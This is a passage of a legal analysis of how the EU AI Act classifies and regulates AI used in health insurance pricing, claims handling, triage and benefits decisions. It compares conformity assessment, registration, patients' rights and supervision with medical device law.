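Unlike point 5(b) on credit scoring, point 5(c) has no express exception for detecting financial fraud, so a pricing system remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud. A fraud tool falls outside point 5(c) only if it is a separate system that does not assess risk or set prices. This is consistent with Recital 58, under which fraud detection is generally not high-risk. Such tools can still do serious harm because, as the Actuarial Association of Europe points out, a fraud flag may put someone on a database that insurers share and so prevent them from getting cover.

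Tools for designing life insurance products also fall outside point 5(c), unless the insurer intends to use them to assess or price individual cases. A design tool may identify a group that insurers serve badly and even recommend a pricing model for it. The European Commission regards this as an earlier, separate stage in which nobody evaluates a particular person's risk. The difference between such a tool and a high-risk tool that prices a risk group is small, and seems to be that the pricing tool produces the figure customers pay.

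The exclusion of claims handling matters most to patients. In the Commission's view, a system that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, or calculates how much the insurer should pay, does not assess risk or set a price. It accepts that the outcome may affect a customer's enjoyment of the insurance, but does not think this changes the classification.

Software that reads medical records and recommends whether to fund a course of rehabilitation is high-risk under point 5(a) if a public health authority uses it to decide who gets the course. If a private insurer uses the same software to decide on a claim, it falls outside point 5(c), even if the patient and the recommendation are the same. A statutory health insurer's use would probably fall under point 5(a), at least where the insurer counts as a public authority.

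The Act's wording gives the Commission's view some support. Point 5(a) mentions granting and revoking benefits, whereas point 5(c) mentions only risk assessment and pricing. Risk assessment also normally means estimating what a person may cost in future, while claims handling means checking whether a past event meets the terms of a contract.

But the Commission's definitions make the exclusion less certain. They include decisions on whether to "deliver" insurance services, and the Commission justifies covering risk assessment alone partly by its possible effect on the performance of an insurance contract, which consists mostly of paying valid claims.

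Prior approval, where an insurer decides before an operation whether to pay for it, is particularly hard to classify. Software that predicted a patient's complications and their cost would evaluate a risk profile to decide whether to deliver a service, which is very close to the Commission's definition of risk assessment. A claims tool that also recommended cancelling the policy or changing its terms would be easier to classify, because the Commission expressly includes both.

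The Actuarial Association of Europe objects that a refused claim can affect a person as much as an exclusion in the policy, and asks the Commission to explain the distinction. It also suggests adding claims systems to Annex III where automated decisions materially affect access to promised benefits. This suggestion is somewhat more persuasive because the association mostly argues for narrowing point 5(c). Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, notes that the Insurance Distribution Directive already requires fair and efficient claims handling. However, the Directive does not specifically address AI.

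### Are conventional actuarial models AI?

None of these questions arise if an insurer's model is not an AI system. Many insurers use generalised linear models (GLMs) to assess risk and set prices. An analyst chooses the factors and the form of the equation, and a computer estimates each factor's weight from past data. Generalised additive models (GAMs) also allow a factor's effect to follow a curve.

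The German Association of Actuaries, in *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026), gives an invented example from motor insurance, where μ is the expected number of claims:

log(μ) = β₀ + β₁ · age + β₂ · mileage + β₃ · regional class + β₄ · vehicle class

The weight for age is −0.025, so each extra year multiplies the expected number of claims by about 0.975. A driver ten years older has about 22% fewer expected claims, other things being equal. The factor of 1.4 in the health insurance example could come from the same kind of equation, with a weight of about 0.34, but the weights in a neural network could not be interpreted this simply.

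The German actuaries argue that GLMs and GAMs lack the autonomy, adaptiveness and capacity to infer in the Act's definition of an AI system, because experts specify the equation and it stays fixed until they update it. The point about adaptiveness is weak, because the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. The main difficulty for their argument is inference. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) link inference mainly to how developers build a system, including by learning from data, and estimating the weights of a GLM looks much like learning from data.

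The actuaries' best argument nevertheless comes from the same guidelines. They exclude systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the ground that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, which long use may indicate. It is unclear whether this excludes regression itself or only software that speeds it up. The European Commission also excludes simple predictors, but its examples, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are much cruder than an insurance model. It rules out any automatic or exhaustive list, so each model has to be assessed case by case.

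The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the passage on regression applies only to mathematical optimisation, and that a logistic regression used for decisions about people, such as their eligibility for benefits, is an AI system. ICCL adds that under Recital 12 any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing, and that a method's age should be irrelevant. If ICCL is right, a score like the French fund's is within point 5(a). If the actuaries are right, much of public authorities' simple scoring could fall outside the definition of an AI system, along with insurance pricing.

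Insurance Europe wants explicit confirmation that GLMs are not AI systems. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA’s call to clarify the application* (2026), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, instead asked the EU's legislators in April 2026 to remove GLMs and GAMs under human supervision from the high-risk category for life and health insurance. This request suggests that the present definition does not clearly exclude them. The legislators do not appear to have adopted the amendment, since EIOPA sent the Commission a further letter, *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), on 10 July.

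The German actuaries' practical argument is stronger than their reading of the definition. If insurers face the same duties for a readable equation as for a neural network, they have less reason to keep using the equation. But a model can be easy to read and still be unfair. The French score is a sum of coefficients, and its opponents call it discriminatory. The Actuarial Association of Europe itself warns that a factor such as a postcode can stand in for a sensitive characteristic.

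According to Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, European actuaries want systems classified by their autonomy rather than by line of business. Guidelines could hardly achieve that, because point 5(c) itself names life and health insurance. For now, an insurer that prices life cover with a generalised linear model (GLM) can reasonably argue that the Act's high-risk rules do not apply, but the argument might fail. It becomes much weaker if one of the model's inputs is a score from a neural network.

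## Obligations, registration and supervision compared with medical devices

All high-risk systems must meet the same core requirements, however they came to be classified as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 and 17 require the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give deployers usable instructions. The provider must also design the system for human oversight, make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and run a quality management system.

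The two routes differ on most other matters, as the consolidated text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

| | Point 5 only | Medical device only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Home-care eligibility tool | Software that reads scans | Commercial triage tool that predicts which patients will get worse |
| Assessment before marketing | By the provider itself | By a notified body | By a notified body |
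| Registration | EU database for high-risk AI | Medical device database | Both databases |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and insurers | No | Public bodies and private providers of public services |
| Notice to the people affected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right to an explanation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incidents to report under the AI Act | All serious incidents | Only breaches of fundamental rights rules | Only breaches of fundamental rights rules |
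| Usual supervisor | Financial supervisor for insurers; otherwise a national authority or the AI Office | Device authority | Device authority |

The last column applies only if one system can fall under both routes, which the draft guidelines leave in some doubt. The 2026 amending regulation makes this overlap more plausible, because it added a sentence to Article 43(3) about high-risk systems that device law covers and that also fall within Annex III. However, the sentence is not conclusive, since it could also describe a class I device that is high-risk only under Annex III.

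### Who checks the system

For everything in point 5, the Act prescribes internal control: the provider assesses its own system, and nobody outside the company has to review it before it goes into use. Under Annex VI, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the core requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it.

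For AI in a medical device of class IIa or above, a notified body checks the same requirements as part of the assessment under device law. It can examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's evidence insufficient. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also assesses the quality management system and carries out periodic audits. On either route, the provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that a self-learning system makes do not count if the provider specified them in advance.

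A system on both routes follows the device procedure. For a commercial triage tool that predicts which patients will get worse, this means a single assessment by a notified body. But for a class I device, the normal procedure is a declaration by the manufacturer. Device law has no conformity assessment procedure for a tool that a hospital builds for its own use under Article 5(5). The sensible reading is that the hospital uses internal control instead, though this is not explicit in Article 43.

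The timing could also cause problems. According to the recitals of the 2026 amending regulation, notified bodies so far designated only under device law may assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. A device on both routes probably has to comply from 2 December 2027, about eight weeks before that period ends. The amended article is more lenient than the recitals because it only requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It does not specify what a body may do while its application is pending.

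Self-assessment is hardest to defend for emergency software. If a dispatch tool ranks a patient with a heart attack too low, the harm is the same as when a medical device makes that mistake, but only the device has had an independent check. The provider also has little reason to look for unfavourable results. In the Danish trial of call-analysis software, the model detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts brought no clear improvement. A company assessing its own product might measure only detection, and not whether the alerts help dispatchers.

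According to Recital 125, the legislators limited outside assessment of AI systems unrelated to products, "at least in an initial phase", because certifiers had experience mainly of product safety and the risks of these systems were different in nature. Within Annex III, they made an exception only for biometric systems. The legislators' reasoning works fairly well for benefits and insurance, where the main danger is unfair treatment and a device certifier would have little to offer, but badly for triage and dispatch, where the danger is physical injury and notified bodies already assess similar software.

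The Commission can extend outside assessment to point 5 through a delegated act under Article 43(6). It has to consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. In the meantime, market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's training data and, on a reasoned request, its source code, but this outside check will usually come after the system is in use.

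### What the public can look up

Under Article 49, the provider of a point 5 system must register itself and the system in a public EU database before marketing it or putting it into service. The entry describes the system's intended purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works. It also includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Public authorities, and anyone acting on their behalf, must also register their use of the system, with summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments.

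Someone whose council has refused them home care could therefore find out which tool the council uses and what risks the council identified. An insurance customer would learn less, because the provider of a pricing system has to register it, but a private insurer that buys the system does not have to register its use.

Providers must also register systems exempted through the filter in the database. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council kept it and simplified the entry. The provider no longer has to summarise why its system qualifies for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available, but it must still name the condition it relies on. A patients' group could therefore find out that a provider considers its tool merely preparatory, but not why, because the reasoning is now only in a document that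 authorities can request. This saves providers very little work, since they must write that document anyway.

AI that is high-risk only as a medical device is not registered in this database. Its manufacturer uses EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, whose main registration modules became mandatory in May 2026. EUDAMED covers manufacturers, products and certificates, but not which hospitals use a device or how they assessed its effects on patients' rights.

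Article 26(8) fits badly with this division. It bars public authorities from using high-risk systems that are not in the AI database. Taken literally, it would stop a public hospital from using AI that reads scans, because no one registers such devices in that database. The legislators can hardly have intended this, so the ban presumably covers only systems that Article 49 requires providers to register.

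It is also unclear when registration begins. The 2026 amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Registration is in Section 5 and the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, so formally both have applied since 2 August 2026. But they probably have no practical effect yet, because both concern high-risk systems and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. If Section 5 already had practical effect, providers would also have to carry out the conformity assessments it requires, against requirements that do not yet apply.

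A person refused care in early 2027 could still argue that the right to an explanation depends on Annex III, which was not postponed. The argument is unlikely to succeed, but a cautious authority could start recording now how its system contributes to each refusal.

### What patients and customers can ask for

For Annex III systems, Article 27 requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and all deployers of systems for life and health insurance to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Recital 96 mentions healthcare as an area of public services, so this duty could also apply to a private ambulance company or hospital.

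The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected and what harm they might suffer. It also explains how it will handle human oversight and complaints, and what it will do if something goes wrong. A dispatch centre might consider whether its call assistant underrates the urgency of calls from people who speak the local language poorly. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the 2026 amendments, the deployer may include relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of writing them again.

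Deployers must also tell people that they are using an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This is difficult in an emergency, because a recorded notice would delay the call and an unconscious patient could not take it in. Article 26(11) has no exception for emergencies, but it does not prescribe a time or form for the notice, so a statement on a website or a waiting-room wall may have to suffice.

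Article 86 allows a person to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A cut in someone's home-care hours easily qualifies. A place in an emergency department queue is less certain to qualify, though a patient who became seriously ill while waiting would have a good argument.

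None of these three safeguards covers AI that is high-risk only as a medical device. A patient could use Article 86 to ask why a triage tool put them tenth in the queue, but not how software contributed to a missed tumour. National law on patients' rights may help, but it varies. The overlap between the routes matters because patients would lose all three safeguards if a commercial triage device counted as high-risk only under Article 6(1).

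The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of how the AI Act classifies a system. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A private insurer that automatically rejected claims after analysing medical records would have to meet these conditions, even though claims handling falls outside point 5(c).

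Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when an employee approves the result. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. The Court held that the calculation was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The same could be true of health risk scores that a company sells to insurers.

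How far *SCHUFA* applies to triage depends on how closely staff follow the software. In that case, a poor credit score almost always led to refusal. In the Swedish dispatch trial, seeing the model's choice clearly influenced dispatchers, but they overruled it in about one case in five.

Fully automated triage would fall much more clearly under Article 22. A hospital could not realistically ask someone having a heart attack for explicit consent, and the exception that normally allows the use of health data to save a life does not cover automated decisions. Such triage would therefore need a specific law with suitable safeguards.

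### Supervisors and incident reports

The authorities that supervise medical devices normally supervise the AI in them. Under Article 74(6), the financial supervisor oversees an insurer's AI system if the system is directly connected with the insurer's financial services. The Act names no specialist supervisor for emergency calls, non-device triage or public healthcare eligibility, so each member state chooses the authority. Different authorities could therefore supervise two versions of the same triage tool, depending on whether each version assesses patients' conditions. Member states may also appoint a different authority for devices and insurers if they ensure coordination.

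Amended Article 75 also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of some systems built on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The Office, which is the part of the Commission that oversees these models, has this role when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The main exceptions relevant to health are AI related to products under Annex I and systems that financial institutions provide.

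Suppose a company uses its own language model to build an assistant that assesses emergency calls. If the assistant is not a medical device, the AI Office supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the dispatch centre that uses it. If the assistant is a medical device, the device authority takes over supervision. If the company instead sells a pricing system to insurers, the exception for financial institutions does not seem to apply, because the company is not one. The AI Office would supervise the company, and the financial supervisor would supervise the insurer.

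A national authority that suspects an infringement in an area the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. Members of the public can complain to a market surveillance authority about any infringement of the Act, including those involving medical devices. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority.

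Many insurance systems are not high-risk, but financial supervisors still oversee them under insurance law. In August 2025, EIOPA issued an opinion on how supervisors should apply this law, including the Solvency II and Insurance Distribution Directives, to AI. It covers areas such as data quality, fairness, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight, with measures proportionate to the risk. This gives people some protection from unfair tools for handling claims and detecting fraud. But the opinion creates no new duties for insurers and no rights for customers, so it is a weak substitute for Articles 27 and 86.

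Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a benefits tool could count. For medical devices, providers must report only the breaches of fundamental rights rules under the AI Act, because device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries.

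Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. Identifying one may be difficult in emergency care, where a death can have several possible causes. If a patient dies after waiting 50 minutes for an ambulance, the cause could be the software's ranking, a shortage of ambulances or the illness itself. The system's logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months, may be the best evidence of the cause.

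Article 5(5) of the medical device regulation exempts a hospital that builds its own triage tool from most device rules, including those on incident reporting. The AI Act requires device providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights rules. As the tool's maker, the hospital might therefore have no duty to report a death, but its separate duty as a deployer should still require it to inform the authority.

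### Older systems and the reform of device law

The European Commission's draft guidelines give an outdated cut-off for the exemption of systems already on the market. Amended Article 111(2) links the exemption to the date when Chapter III applies, but the sections of that chapter apply from different dates. The law firm Cooley takes the cut-off to be the compliance date for the system concerned, which is 2 December 2027 for point 5 systems. This fits the recitals of the 2026 amending regulation, where the stated purpose is to protect systems sold before the relevant provisions apply.

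The provider only needs to have sold or put into service one unit by then. Later units of the same type and model are covered too, so a company has a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged. It is less clear how much the company can change the design. An insurer that re-estimates the weights in its pricing model every year but keeps the same factors could argue that the design has not changed significantly. That argument would be much harder to defend if the insurer added a new score from a neural network.

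Older systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030. Cooley describes 2030 as a special extended deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Relying on that description is risky for anyone selling a new system, because the date appears in the rule on older systems. A company that first sells an eligibility tool to a town council in 2028 should expect to comply immediately. A private insurer's old pricing model might never have to comply if its design stays the same.

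Providers of medical devices may also get lighter duties. New Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law and other product laws already protect people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. The Commission can then limit the overlapping duties. This power covers only systems on the Annex I route, so it cannot lighten the duties of providers of benefits tools or non-device dispatch systems.

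A more radical change is under negotiation. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would relax the classification of some devices and end fixed five-year recertification, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The proposal would also move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, whose own laws are supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements. The 2026 amending regulation has already moved machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

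RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has approved a version of the revisions that largely retains the Commission's proposal. As EU health ministers met in September, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned against removing medical devices from the AI Act in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members earn money from testing, but the concern is reasonable, because patients' protection would then depend on how fully device law replaced the AI Act's requirements.

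Under amended Article 2(2), only a handful of the Act's articles apply to AI that is high-risk because it is related to a Section B product, and Articles 26, 27 and 86 are not among them. The move would therefore have a strange effect on triage: the duties on impact assessment, notice and explanation would all still apply to a simple tool that only puts a nurse's categories in order and is not a medical device, but might not apply to a commercial device that predicts which patients will get worse, even though Annex III lists emergency triage.
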